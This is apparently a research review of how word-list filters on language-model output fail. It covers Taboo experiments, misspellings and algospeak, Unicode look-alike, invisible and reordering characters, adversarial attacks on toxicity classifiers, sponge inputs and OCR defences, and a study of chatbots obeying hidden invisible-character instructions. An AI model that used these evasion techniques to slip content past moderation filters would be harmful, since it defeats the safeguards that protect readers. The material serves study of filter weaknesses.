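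The scoring tool was also imperfect. The researchers judged 100 of GPT-2's continuations themselves and agreed with the tool on 80%. Such tools tend to give high toxicity scores to harmless sentences like "I'm a gay man", so some of the remaining text scored as toxic may have been harmless. But they also rely heavily on swear words, which should have made a filter that removes swear words look good, and the filter still achieved little by this measure.

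### Playing Taboo in Italian

*Don't Say It!* is a more recent and more direct test, because the forbidden words in Taboo are the ones a speaker most wants to use. For each of 194 cards copied from an Italian edition of the game, the model had to describe the target word in at most 30 words. The researchers tested two open models, Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They ran gpt-oss both with and without reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

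The researchers compared descriptions written with no rule, with an instruction to avoid the forbidden words and their relatives, with tokens banned in advance, and with backtracking. A description complied if it contained no forbidden word, no related form and not the target word itself:

| Condition | Gemma | gpt-oss without reasoning | gpt-oss with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
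| Instruction | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Tokens banned in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Backtracking | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |

With no rule, Gemma used a forbidden word or a related form on almost two thirds of the cards, which confirms that the lists contained the natural words for the task. An instruction alone prevented most violations, and for gpt-oss with reasoning it led to higher compliance than either ban.

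The bans enforced the forbidden list almost perfectly. The only exceptions were a few forbidden words or related forms that gpt-oss wrote under backtracking, on at most about 1.5% of cards. Many of the failures under the bans came from the model writing the target word, which was not on the list and which the instructions never told it to avoid. All of Gemma's failures were of this kind. It leaked the target on 1.5% of cards with the advance ban and 3.6% with backtracking. Without reasoning, gpt-oss leaked the target on 17.5% of cards under either ban, but it had already done so on 12.9% with no rule.

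The researchers also tried to suppress the forbidden concepts inside Gemma by altering its internal activity. Compliance rose only to 55.7%, and nearly half of a sample of these descriptions switched to another language, such as English or French. About 6% of the sampled descriptions written under a ban also switched, which was possible because a list of Italian words doesn't cover their English translations.

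To test whether the descriptions still conveyed the target, the researchers had both models guess it, and counted a guess as successful if the target's first token was among the ten that the guessing model considered most likely. When Gemma guessed from its own descriptions, it succeeded on 24.7% of cards with no rule, 11.3% with the instruction, 17.5% with the advance ban and 17.0% with backtracking. When gpt-oss guessed from the same descriptions, the figures were 9.3%, 3.6%, 7.7% and 8.8%, in the same order. The bans thus made Gemma's descriptions somewhat less informative, but the instruction reduced their informativeness more. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes a model overcautious and vague, while a ban pushes it towards a less obvious but more precise paraphrase.

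Eight people also guessed, and they found the target for 38% of the descriptions written under a ban and 23% of those written under the instruction. With only about 60 descriptions in each group, chance could explain the difference. The study reports no human result for descriptions written without a rule, so it cannot show how much the bans lowered people's accuracy.

The rate of correct guesses was low throughout, even when the models could use any word, so much of the difficulty came from poor descriptions and poor guessing rather than the bans. Under a ban, Gemma described semolina as a small, often salty drop of liquid, like a tear. When people described the cards, guessers were right 85% of the time for carefully written descriptions and 95% for spontaneous ones, which the speaker could improve along the way. Those descriptions mostly obeyed the same rules, so a skilled speaker loses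 little by avoiding the forbidden words.

Some of the correct guesses may have come from descriptions that leaked the target, but meaning clearly can survive a ban that removes every listed word. If a provider had banned these words to keep readers from recognising the subject, the ban would have failed for more than a third of the descriptions that people read, even though the software almost always enforced the list correctly.

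## Why misspelled words pass the filter and keep their meaning

Misspelling a forbidden word is much easier for a model than paraphrasing it, which requires finding a description that still makes sense. A word-list filter looks for exact matches, so changing a single character gets the word past it. Readers usually still understand the word at once because they can recover it from cues such as some of its letters, its length, its sound or the sentence around it. In "what the h3ck", three of the four letters are unchanged, and few English words fit after "what the".

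### Counting the variants of "heck"

With an alphabet of 26 letters, a writer can make 233 different strings from "heck" by changing one thing:

| Change | Number of results | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a letter | 4 | hck, hek |
| Replace a letter | 100 | hecc, hick |
| Insert a letter | 126 | hecck, heack |
| Swap two neighbours | 3 | hcek, hekc |
| Total | 233 | |

Each of the four letters has 25 possible replacements, which gives 100 strings. Any of 26 letters can be inserted in five places, which gives 5 × 26 = 130 insertions, but adding an "h" before the initial "h" produces the same string as adding one after it. Each of the four letters causes one such duplicate, so 126 different strings remain. For a word of n letters, the total is at most 52n + 25, or 545 for ten letters.

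Whole-word matching on "heck" misses all 233 strings. Substring matching catches the 52 with a letter added at the start or end, such as "hecks", and misses the other 181.

Many of these strings would not work as disguises, because a reader takes "deck", "neck" and "hack" for different words. Adding all 233 to the list would hardly slow the search, but the filter would then block every answer that uses the word "neck". It would still miss words with two changes, and replacing two letters of "heck" can produce 6 × 25² = 3,750 strings.

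Digits and symbols add more spellings. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano, 2018) lists characters that can stand for each letter. Counting capitals, there are three forms of "h" (h, H, #), three of "e" (e, E, 3), four of "c" (c, C, (, <) and two of "k" (k, K). These can be combined freely, so "heck" has 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 72 forms. A filter that converts text to lower case reduces these to 12, including "heck" itself.

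Other tricks multiply the number of forms. If the writer can put any of ten punctuation marks, or nothing, into each of the three gaps between letters, the 12 forms become 12 × 11³ = 15,972. If each of the word's four characters can also appear once, twice or three times in a row, the total is about 1.3 million. With no limit on repetition, the number of forms is infinite.

A provider that lists variants one by one has to anticipate every form, because a writer needs only one that is missing from the list. The alternative is approximate matching, in which a program measures how closely a string resembles an entry. Altering characters also lets content other than swearing escape a literal comparison. In *A genomics–based profanity–safe Web forum*, Mogollón Pinzón and Rojas-Galeano give advertisements and attacks on trademarks as examples from forums.

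### Types of disguised spelling

Disguised spellings differ in which cues they leave for the reader:

| Type | Example | Main cue that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or dropped letter | hecc, hck | most of the letters |
| Digit or symbol for a letter | h3ck | the word's outline |
| Masked letter | h*ck | length and the other letters |
| Spaces or punctuation | h e c k, h.e.c.k | every letter, in order |
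| Repetition | heeeeck | every letter, in order |
| Sound-alike | hekk | pronunciation |
| New coinage | "unalive" for "kill" | knowledge of the new word |

Writing with digits and symbols in place of letters is called leet speak. Characters from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "е", can have the same effect without any visible change. Writers also combine types of misspelling, as in "h3kk".

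Algospeak is vocabulary that people adopt to avoid automated moderation. Some of it is ordinary misspelling, but it also includes new coinages, which may look nothing like the words they replace. "Unalive" does not resemble "kill" or "suicide", so a program that looks for near matches will miss it too. A reader who has never seen the word has to work out its meaning from its parts or the context.

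A provider can add a made-up word to its list once the word becomes common enough to notice. Substitutes that are already ordinary words are harder to block. For example, some social media users write "corn" for "porn", but a filter that blocked "corn" would also block recipes that mention it.

### How readers recover the word

A well-known internet text claims, in jumbled spelling, that researchers at Cambridge University found letter order to be unimportant for reading. No such study existed, but the claim was partly right. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, tested it by having 30 students read 80 sentences in which about 40% of the words had swapped letters. Reading speed depended on where the swap was:

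| Position of the swapped letters | Example | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | problem | 255 |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 |
| End of the word | problme | 189 |
| Beginning of the word | rpoblem | 163 |

The students answered questions about the sentences with high accuracy, although half of them said they had not understood a few words. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge notes that people often fail to notice swapped letters inside words.

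Replacing letters slows readers much more than changing their order. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced letters inside a word, as in "pncblem" for "problem", and quadrupled when dissimilar letters replaced the beginning, as in "fyoblem". That experiment and Rayner and colleagues' own both altered many words, whereas someone evading a word list can leave the rest of the sentence intact. But Rayner and colleagues altered only words of more than four letters. One wrong letter in "heck" removes a quarter of the word, so the reader depends more on context.

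Sound also helps readers recognize misspelled words. In an eye-tracking study of teenagers, *The role of phonology in lexical access in teenagers* (2020), misspelled words generally took longer to read than correct ones, but the delay was smaller when the misspelling sounded the same as the real word and looked very similar. "Hekk" resembles "heck" in both ways.

Readers do not have to decode a digit in a word consciously. In *Are letter identity and letter order encoding functionally separable?*, Marcet, Ros-García and colleagues (2026) showed 30 Spanish speakers a string in capitals for 50 milliseconds, then a string in small letters, and asked whether the second string was a word. People recognised "neutral" in 593 milliseconds on average after "NEUTRAL", 601 after "NEVTRAL" and 608 after "NEZTRAL". The "V" disrupted reading less than the "Z" because it looks more like a "U". Marcet and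 colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which "M4T3R1AL" helped people recognise "MATERIAL" more than "M6T8R26L" did. These differences are only a few milliseconds, so they show that the first stages of reading tolerate similar shapes, but they don't measure how well people understand a disguised word.

*A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex* (Agrawal, Hari and Arun, 2020) proposes an explanation for how people read jumbled words. In their model, each letter shape produces a response in the brain's visual areas, these responses add up to a code for the whole string, and the brain compares that code with those of known words. A reader would then find the closest known word, whereas a word-list filter matches only exact spellings.

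The more a writer changes a word, the fewer people will understand it. "H**k" could be "heck", "hook", "hawk" or "honk", and readers can tell which only from the rest of the sentence. They must also already know the hidden word. *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing* (2022), a survey of how 150 scientific publications print offensive words, gives the example of a racial slur with its two middle letters replaced by asterisks. A reader who does not know the history of racism in America can hardly guess it.

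Language models can also recover disguised words. They receive text as token numbers rather than shapes, so they cannot use the visual resemblance between "3" and "E". They have to learn the connection from texts in which people use one for the other, or infer the word from its context. Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025) used context in *The Lies Characters Tell*. They replaced the non-Latin characters in disguised words with a marker and had language models fill in the blanks, because writers keep finding new Unicode substitutes that a fixed conversion table would not contain.

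A chatbot can interpret a disguised word that its input filter missed. If a user types "h3ck", a filter that lists only "heck" lets the message through, and the model may still respond to the word the user meant.

### What word lists miss in human writing

Sood, Antin and Churchill (2012), in *Using Crowdsourcing to Improve Profanity Detection*, measured how much swearing word lists catch. They took 6,354 comments from a social news site, each of which at least three paid workers had judged. The workers were told to count disguised swear words as well, and they found profanity in 9.4% of the comments. The researchers then tried two lists that forum operators and internet users had shared online:

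| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| List from phorum.com | 20% | 64% |
| List from noswearing.com | 37% | 56% |
| Both lists | 39% | 52% |
| Both lists, also matching related word forms | 41% | 49% |
| noswearing.com list with edit distance | 42% | 55% |

Even the best of these methods missed more than half of the profane comments, and misspelling was only one of the causes. In the last row, the program also looked for words within a small edit distance of an entry, meaning words that a few single-character changes would turn into that entry. This raised the recall of the noswearing.com list by only five percentage points. Either the program was too strict to recognise many disguises, or much of the missed profanity was slang and other words that didn't resemble anything on the list.

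More direct evidence about spelling comes from Laboreiro's doctoral thesis, *Noise reduction and normalization of microblogging messages* (2018), which examines SAPO Desporto, a Portuguese sports news site whose filter rejected any comment containing one of about 250 forbidden strings. Three annotators marked every swear word in 2,500 published comments. They found 783 uses, 544 of which (69%) had an altered spelling.

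The site's list contained six of the ten most common swear words, which together accounted for 382 uses, almost half of the total. But Laboreiro found only 22 cases in which a listed word was spelled exactly as on the list, probably in comments posted before the site added the word. Most of the rest got through because users had changed the spelling. The listed words also tended to have the most variants, which suggests that the filter encouraged users to invent them.

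Most disguises were simple. In 454 of the 544 cases the writer had used a single method. These were the five most common:

| Single method | Uses |
|---|---|
| Replacing a letter with another letter | 111 |
| Repeating a letter | 83 |
| Inserting punctuation | 40 |
| Replacing a letter with a digit | 39 |
| Adding an accent | 38 |

A few disguises became standard. "Kornudo", for "cornudo" (a man whose wife is unfaithful), appeared 29 times, so it would have been worth adding to the list. But 80% of the disguises appeared only once. Adding every disguise in these comments would have made the list much longer and caught few new comments.

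The 69% figure is not the filter's error rate, because comments that the filter rejected never appeared on the site and nobody knows how many swear words it stopped. The missing comments also make disguised spellings look more common than they were among all the comments people tried to post. Laboreiro also counted every unusual spelling as deliberate, although some were probably mistakes.

People disguise words even when there is no filter to avoid. Laboreiro cites another paper by Sood, Antin and Churchill about the news site Yahoo! Buzz, which did not filter comments. They identified the 33 terms most likely to have made readers call a comment profane, and a word list would have missed 25 of them. Laboreiro suggests that people may use an asterisk to make a swear word milder out of respect for the reader, repeat letters to imitate speech or add emphasis, or adopt a shared spelling to show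 they belong to a group. A word list will therefore miss some words whose writers were not trying to evade it.

### Players who try again after a block

Evasion is easier to recognise when a filter blocks a message and the same person immediately tries another version. Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, looked for such sequences on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, where text flagged as unsafe is replaced with a row of "#" signs. They recorded 336 hours of public chat in four games and used text recognition software to extract 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. Roblox had masked some or all of the text in 88,273 messages, about 4% of the total.

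To study evasion, the researchers read 12,612 messages from 94 users. They found several ways in which players reworded a masked message:

- Changing the spelling, for example by adding or dropping letters or writing a word as it sounds.
- Using digits and symbols, as in "n@me".
- Using abbreviations and code words that made sense only in context.
- Writing numbers as words after Roblox had masked the digits.
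- Splitting a word or sentence over several messages.

Splitting words was the most common method in the messages studied. One player wrote "numbe" in one message and "r" in the next. Neither message contains the word "number", but anyone reading the chat can put the two together. A filter that checks one message at a time cannot, however many misspellings its list contains.

Some players tested the filter systematically. When Roblox masked the name of the chat service Discord, one player tried an abbreviation, complained about the blocked text, and then described how the name starts and ends. The player could learn something about what the filter blocked from each masked attempt and use it to choose the next one.

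These findings do not measure how well a word list performs. Roblox's filter is proprietary, and Kaushik and colleagues saw only the text it left on the screen. The filter sometimes masked whole phrases that contained no obvious keyword, and Roblox says the filter uses AI to judge context. The researchers therefore could not tell which rule had blocked a message or why the next version got through. Some spellings that looked like deliberate disguises may also have been children's mistakes or text-recognition errors.

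The researchers chose the 94 users from people with at least seven masked messages, because they expected such users to be more likely to evade the filter. These users were therefore not typical players. The study shows what persistent users do but gives no estimate of how many players disguise words or how often a disguise succeeds.

### When a language model is the writer

A forum user may disguise a word to get a comment published, but a language model normally doesn't choose spellings for that reason. It has no information about the word list, and whether the filter will block the answer doesn't affect its next token. It produces a disguised spelling only when something has made those tokens likely.

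The most direct cause of misspelled output is a request from the user. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model that follows instructions well can reversibly rewrite its own output, so the filter checks only the rewritten text.

This gives a chatbot user more freedom than a forum writer. A forum comment has to make sense to strangers, so its disguised words must stay close to their normal spelling, as most did on the Portuguese site. A chatbot user who asks for a disguise is usually its only reader, so it can be a cipher that would puzzle strangers, such as "ifdl" for "heck". The model also does the rewriting, so disguising a whole page takes the user no more effort than disguising one word.

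Imitation is another cause. A model continues the text it receives, so a prompt full of phrases like "wut the hekk" makes similar spellings more likely in the answer. Gehman and colleagues found that toxic prompts had a related effect on GPT-2. A modern chatbot, trained to be polite, probably copies its user's language less readily.

The model may also have learned a disguised spelling from its training text. In comments like those on the Portuguese site, "kornudo" is a common way to write the word. Filtering the training data with a word list could make this worse, because the filter would remove documents with the standard spelling and keep those that contain only disguised forms. The disguised forms would then make up a larger share of the training text.

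Banning tokens while a model writes can have a similar effect, because banning "heck" may make "hecc" or "h*ck" more likely. Rewarding a model during training for answers that pass a word list could also make such spellings more common, because a misspelled swear word would earn the reward as easily as a polite answer.

Without these influences, a model usually writes a word in its standard spelling, the one a list is most likely to contain. Word lists are therefore better at preventing accidental exposure, where a user who asked about trains gets an answer with "heck" in it. In a hypothetical case where "heck" would appear in 1,000 answers, 980 times in its standard spelling and 20 times in an altered spelling, a list containing only "heck" would stop 98% of the cases.

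A determined user, however, can try again whenever an answer is blocked. If each attempt had a 10% chance of getting past the filter, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real users can do better, because they learn from each failure, as the players on Roblox did. A word list is also predictable, so a spelling that gets through once will keep getting through until the provider changes the list.

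The two cases overlap when a user publishes what the model wrote. Someone might ask a chatbot for insults in disguised spelling and post them on a forum, where people who didn't ask for them will read them. The list fails to protect these readers because it failed to stop the determined user. But strangers have to understand the insults, so the user can't rely on a private code like "ifdl" and has to choose spellings that resemble the original words.

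## Look-alike and invisible characters

Unicode allows changes to a word that, unlike the "3" in "h3ck", readers can't see. The word still looks like "heck" on the screen, but the computer stores a different string, so a search for "heck" fails.

### How different strings come to look the same

Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, describes how software displays stored text. The software reads the bytes as code points and looks up the character for each one. It then carries out the instructions given by any control characters, such as "start a new line", and draws the remaining characters with the glyphs in the font. Two different strings can look the same on screen when a font draws two characters alike, a character has no visible glyph, or a control character moves or erases text.

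A word-list filter checks the stored characters, while a reader sees only how they are displayed. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) studied changes to text that exploit this difference. They called a change imperceptible if the text looks the same as before, or so similar that an average reader would not notice. The paper's title, for example, contains 1,000 invisible characters.

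They divided the changes into four classes. In this table, square brackets mark characters that the reader does not see as such:

| Class | Stored string | Intended display |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | h e c k | heck |
| Invisible character | h [zero-width space] e c k | heck |
| Look-alike character | h [Cyrillic е] c k | heck |
| Reordering | [right-to-left override] k c e h | heck |
| Deletion | h x [backspace] e c k | heck |

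Invisible characters have ordinary uses. A zero-width space marks a place where a line may break, and a zero-width joiner links characters that belong together, such as the parts of a family emoji. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file, and found 130 that left no visible trace, though some may show up in other programs. Putting any one of these 130 characters, or nothing, into each of the three gaps in "heck" gives 131³ − 1, or about 2.2 million, altered strings that should all look like the same word.

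Spammers used this trick before researchers tested it on language software. Boucher and colleagues mention a 2018 discussion among the developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin about zero-width characters in blackmail emails. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a 2018 phishing method in which attackers put zero-width characters inside malicious web addresses to get them past Microsoft Office 365's security checks.

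Look-alike characters have also been used for fraud. In July 2000, scammers collected PayPal passwords through the address "paypaI.com", which has a capital "I" in place of the final "l". When Boucher and colleagues replaced an "a" in "paypal" with the Cyrillic "а", Google Translate's English-to-Russian system returned "папа", the Russian for "dad". Some people use look-alikes only for decoration. *Data interference* (2025) gives examples of the word "love" written in characters that a search for the ordinary spelling would miss.

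Reordering exploits the Unicode control characters that set display order. Unicode includes them because texts often mix left-to-right scripts with right-to-left ones, such as Arabic and Hebrew. In an example from *Bad Characters*, the screen shows "Send money to account 1234", but the stored text has a right-to-left override followed by "4321". A translation system processes the stored order, so the account number in its French translation is 4321.

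Deletions use control characters such as the backspace, which erases the character before it, and the carriage return, which goes back to the start of the line so that the text after it overwrites what was there. Deletions are harder to use than the other changes because text copied from the screen usually lacks the erased characters, so an attacker generally has to send the stored string straight to the program. They also depend on the display. A terminal applies a backspace, but web browsers generally do not, so characters meant to be erased would probably remain visible in a chatbot's web page.

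### What a matcher and a tokenizer receive

An exact matcher compares code points. None of the four altered strings in the table contains the consecutive code points for "heck", so both whole-word and substring matching miss them.

The position of the zero-width space affects which filters miss the word. If it comes before the "h", the four letters are still next to each other, so substring matching finds them. A program that splits the text at ordinary spaces and looks up each word would still miss the word, because it now has five characters.

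Control characters can also cause over-blocking. If the stored text contains "heck", four backspaces and then "dear", a terminal shows only "dear". The filter still finds "heck" and blocks the answer, even though no reader would see the word.

A tokenizer receives the same code points and converts them into tokens for the model. Many language systems in 2021 replaced anything outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" token. According to Boucher and colleagues, an invisible character could add such a token or break a word into shorter pieces, and a look-alike could turn a common word into a rare or unknown one. When text was reordered, the model received the letters in their stored order, and when a letter was deleted, it received both the erased letter and the backspace.

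Tokenizers that start from bytes do not need an "unknown" token because they can represent any character by its bytes. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for Unicode text, the Cyrillic "е" takes two bytes and the zero-width space takes three. If the tokenizer has no larger token that covers these bytes, it can pass them to the model individually. The model then receives the whole string in an unusual form, which it may have learned to interpret from its training text.

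One well-placed change therefore always defeats an exact matcher that does not clean the text first. The same change only shifts a learned model's result by an amount that is hard to predict, so an attacker has to search for changes that shift it far enough.

### Experiments on eight models

Boucher and colleagues automated this search with differential evolution, a method that improves a group of candidate solutions by recombining them. The program began with 32 random candidates, each a set of changes to a sentence, and ran for up to ten rounds. A new candidate replaced an old one if it moved the model's output at least as far in the desired direction. The program needed only the model's outputs, so it also worked on commercial services whose internal workings were secret.

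The researchers allowed up to five changes per sentence. Each change inserted an invisible character, substituted a look-alike, added a letter followed by a backspace, or swapped two neighbouring characters using ten control characters. They tested five open models and three commercial services on translation, toxicity detection and three other language tasks.

The test of IBM's open toxicity classifier used 250 toxic sentences from discussions among Wikipedia editors. Look-alikes, reorderings and deletions reduced the classifier's performance by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect, probably because the classifier's tokenizer ignored them. Finding the changes for one sentence took 18 seconds on average.

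They repeated the experiment with 50 sentences on Google's Perspective API, which Gehman and colleagues had used to score GPT-2's text. Every system in the study was vulnerable to at least three of the four classes, and most were vulnerable to all four.

In one example, the sentence "You are a coward and a fool" had a toxicity score of 96.8%. When the researchers inserted five letters, each followed by a backspace, the score fell to 8.2%, although the displayed sentence was the same.

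A word filter that lists both "fool" and "coward" would still have blocked this sentence. Two of the inserted letters fall inside "fool", so an exact search misses it. But the nearest change to "coward" comes just before its first letter, so substring matching still finds the word. The researchers chose these changes to mislead a classifier, and such changes do not always fall inside the listed words.

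The table gives the highest success rates on the other three tasks when the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer:

| Task | Test set | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | 100 sentence pairs | 80.0% |
| Find the names of people, places and organisations | 500 entries | 90.2% |
| Identify the emotion in a text | 500 entries | 79.2% |

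The figure for names is based on a lenient measure of the attacker's success, which required only one wrongly labelled token. On the first task, about a third of attempts would have succeeded without any change to the input, because one of the three target answers was always correct. Invisible characters had no effect on the models for names and emotions.

The models tested date from 2021 or earlier. Most were small, and none had any protection against such characters, so these results don't show how often a current model would fail.

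### Reading the text from a picture

Boucher and colleagues proposed a defence that works from what a reader sees. The system renders the text as an image, converts the image back into text with optical character recognition (OCR), and passes the result to the original model. Invisible characters do not appear in the image, and a good OCR program reads the Cyrillic "е" as an ordinary "e".

They tested the defence on English-to-French translation, using 500 altered sentences for each type of change. The defence stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used look-alikes. But it also lowered the scores for unaltered sentences by 6.2%, because the OCR program sometimes misread normal text.

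The test favoured the defence in two ways. The researchers had tuned the OCR program to the font they used for the pictures. They also reused sentences that their search had optimised against the unprotected model in the earlier experiment. A real attacker could instead run the search against the whole system, including the OCR program.

In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) used accents to make OCR programs and other image-based systems misread text. Unicode has combining marks that add an accent to the character before them, so a writer can put a hook or a dot on any letter. These marks are visible, unlike the changes in *Bad Characters*, but they hardly disturb a reader. The researchers chose the marks with a search similar to the one in that paper.

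The table shows the results for several systems with up to five marks per text. The scores measure different things, so only the fall within each row is comparable:

| System | Score without marks | Score with marks |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's toxicity classifier behind an OCR program | 87.6 | 31.8 |
| English–French translation behind an OCR program | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| German–English translation directly from pictures of text | 57.9 | 24.5 |
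| Question answering from individual characters, without pictures | 67.6 | 5.0 |

Two marks were enough to push the protected toxicity classifier's accuracy below 50%, worse than guessing. The classifier accepted toxic text, such as the altered form of "Your house is ugly, too", and flagged harmless text, such as "Pic of the day Wednesday".

People coped much better. The researchers asked 194 people to retype sentences without the marks, and the share of correct answers ranged from 93.3% to 97.9%. The participants also judged whether 12 short sentences were toxic. Their accuracy was at least 93% on all but one, "this band sucks anyways", where it was 80.4%. Some may have thought this sentence was not rude enough to count as toxic.

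The suggested remedy is to remove combining marks before drawing the picture. The published rule covers 112 code points, including all the marks used in the experiments, but the paper counts 256 combining marks in Unicode, so a provider would need to extend the rule. Accents also distinguish words in many languages, so a system for those languages may need to keep them.

An output filter could use OCR too, by reading a picture of the answer and searching the result for listed words. It would then catch "heck" with an invisible character inside. But it would miss "heck" if the OCR program misread it as "neck", and block a harmless answer if the program misread "neck" as "heck". The filter would also lose the speed and predictability that make a word list attractive.

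### Inputs that make a model slow

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) studied a different kind of attack, the sponge example, which is an input that makes a model use as much time or energy as possible (*Sponge Examples*). Two inputs of the same length can require very different amounts of time or energy, partly because they can contain different numbers of tokens.

The paper illustrates this with "Athazagoraphobia", a 16-letter word for the fear of being forgotten. A common English vocabulary splits it into four tokens. With one typing error, "Athazagoraphpbia", it becomes seven tokens, and with a slash in place of every second letter it becomes sixteen. A translation model also runs once for every token it writes, so an input that leads to a long output takes even more computation.

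The researchers searched for such inputs by repeatedly altering and recombining texts and keeping those that took longest to process. Their sponge examples often made language models use 30 times as much time and energy. A 50-character input to Microsoft's translation service raised the response time from one millisecond to about six seconds.

Security researchers distinguish a system's integrity, whether its results are correct, from its availability, whether it delivers them in time. A disguised word that gets past a filter is a failure of integrity. A sponge example can instead reduce availability by delaying a correct result. If a classifier takes six seconds to reject an answer, no forbidden text appears, but the user has to wait, and a flood of such requests could make the service unusable for everyone.

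A delay lets text evade the filter only if the provider shows the text before the check finishes. This could happen if the software lets an answer through when the filter takes too long, or if it checks text in the background, as Amazon's asynchronous mode does.

*Bad Characters* combined the two ideas and used its four classes of change to slow down a translation model. Reorderings slowed it most, partly because they add so many characters, but the slowdown was smaller than in *Sponge Examples*. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) applies such attacks to spiking neural networks, which imitate the pulses of nerve cells and can run on low-energy chips.

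### What these studies imply for word lists

Glukhov and colleagues cite *Bad Characters*, *Sponge Examples* and *When Vision Fails* as evidence that syntactic methods can be unreliable, then give misspelled words as an example. Two of Glukhov's co-authors, Ilia Shumailov and Nicolas Papernot, also co-wrote all three cited studies.

The citations fit the claim only loosely. The three studies test learned models rather than word lists, and none is about misspelling forbidden words. *Bad Characters* contrasts its changes with spelling mistakes, which readers notice. *Sponge Examples* uses a misspelling only to show that it increases the number of tokens.

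The basic argument of *Bad Characters* does apply to word lists. A filter that searches the stored string can miss a word that every reader sees. This follows from how exact matching works, so it needs no experiment. Invisible characters are effective against an unprotected word list, although they did not affect IBM's classifier at all.

Search engines provide evidence closer to exact matching, since they compare the words in a query with the words in stored pages. When Boucher and colleagues searched Google for "The meaning of life", it reported about 990 million results, but the same query with 250 invisible characters returned none, at least until they told Google about the problem. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues later used unusual encodings to control the results for particular queries on Google, Bing and an open-source search engine. Search engines do much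 more than match strings, so these results don't directly measure how a word list would perform.

The percentages from the experiments, such as a 75% fall in a classifier's performance, don't show how many altered words a list would miss. That number depends on whether the writer altered every listed word and whether the filter cleans the text first. An attacker who faces an unprotected list doesn't need to run a search.

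*When Vision Fails* matters for a word list only if the filter reads pictures of the text. A plain matcher misses "heck" with any accent on the "e". The study shows that adding an OCR program would not reliably solve this problem.

*Sponge Examples* is the least relevant to word lists. The Aho–Corasick search makes at most two moves per character, so no choice of characters can make it much slower. But certain inputs can make some regular expressions very slow. Suppose a provider writes the pattern `(h+)+eck` to catch repeated letters. A row of 30 "h"s can be divided into groups in more than 500 million ways, and software that tries the alternatives one by one may try them all before reporting no match. The pattern `h+eck` matches the same strings without this problem.

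The experiments also altered text people submit to a model, whereas an output filter checks text the model writes. As with misspellings, a model is unlikely to write a zero-width space inside "heck" unless the user asks for it or the model is copying text that already contains one.

Invisible characters are most useful to someone who wants to publish the text, because an insult containing one reads normally, while a misspelled insult might look odd to strangers.

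### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Many recent measurements concern detectors that estimate whether a person or an AI wrote a text. These are learned models, like the toxicity classifiers. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) replaced a growing share of the characters in AI-written texts with look-alikes and tested them on a detector based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019:

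| Share of characters replaced | Texts that escaped detection |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 15% | 40% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 30% | 41% |

The detector still caught most of the texts when about 89 characters in each had been replaced, but a single look-alike is enough to hide a listed word from an exact matcher.

Simple cleaning can undo much of the damage. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) found that zero-width characters led one detector to label 98.5% of human-written texts as AI-written. Removing these characters lowered the rate to 1.0% and restored 97% of the documents byte for byte. Converting look-alikes back to ordinary letters returned detection to between 86% and 104% of its normal level. The paper concludes that a high success rate for such an attack mainly shows that nobody cleaned the text. The same could apply to the 2021 results, since those models also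 received uncleaned text.

Some products and prototypes already handle these characters. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) reports that the plagiarism checker Turnitin appears to resist look-alikes and can still find the sources of copied text. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes a scanner that checks the text reaching AI agents that make payments. The scanner detected look-alikes, zero-width characters and the extra-wide Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting, but it missed instructions in Base64, a common way to write data as letters and digits. Standard Unicode normalisation is not enough by itself, because it merges only some variants of a character (*No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, 2026).

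There is less evidence about commercial moderation services. The test of Perspective in *Bad Characters* is five years old, and Google may have changed the service since. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) extends the work to Chinese script and tests how well language models moderate text with visually disguised characters.

Current chatbots may also be able to read text that a person cannot see. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) hid instructions in invisible characters and measured how often five models followed them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet followed them in 47.4% of the tests, Claude Opus in 30.1% and Claude Haiku in 25.0%, compared with 10.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 0.9% for its GPT-4o-mini. Without tools such as code execution, the models complied at most 17% of the time. Both companies have released newer models since.

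A word list that checks the user's message would not recognise "heck" in this hidden form, and neither would a person reading the conversation. The study recommends removing suspicious sequences before they reach the model, but warns against deleting every zero-width character. Several Indian scripts need zero-width joiners to display words correctly, and many emoji would split into separate parts without them.

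## Undoing disguises, and the innocent text that filters block

Removing invisible characters is one of several ways to help a word list catch disguised spellings. Each one makes the filter match more strings, some of them innocent. Even a plain word list matches some innocent strings.

### Scunthorpe and "check"

In April 1996, the internet provider AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts. The filter searched for substrings, and the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell a vulgar word. Programmers still call this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem. A filter that flags "check" because it contains "heck" makes the same mistake.

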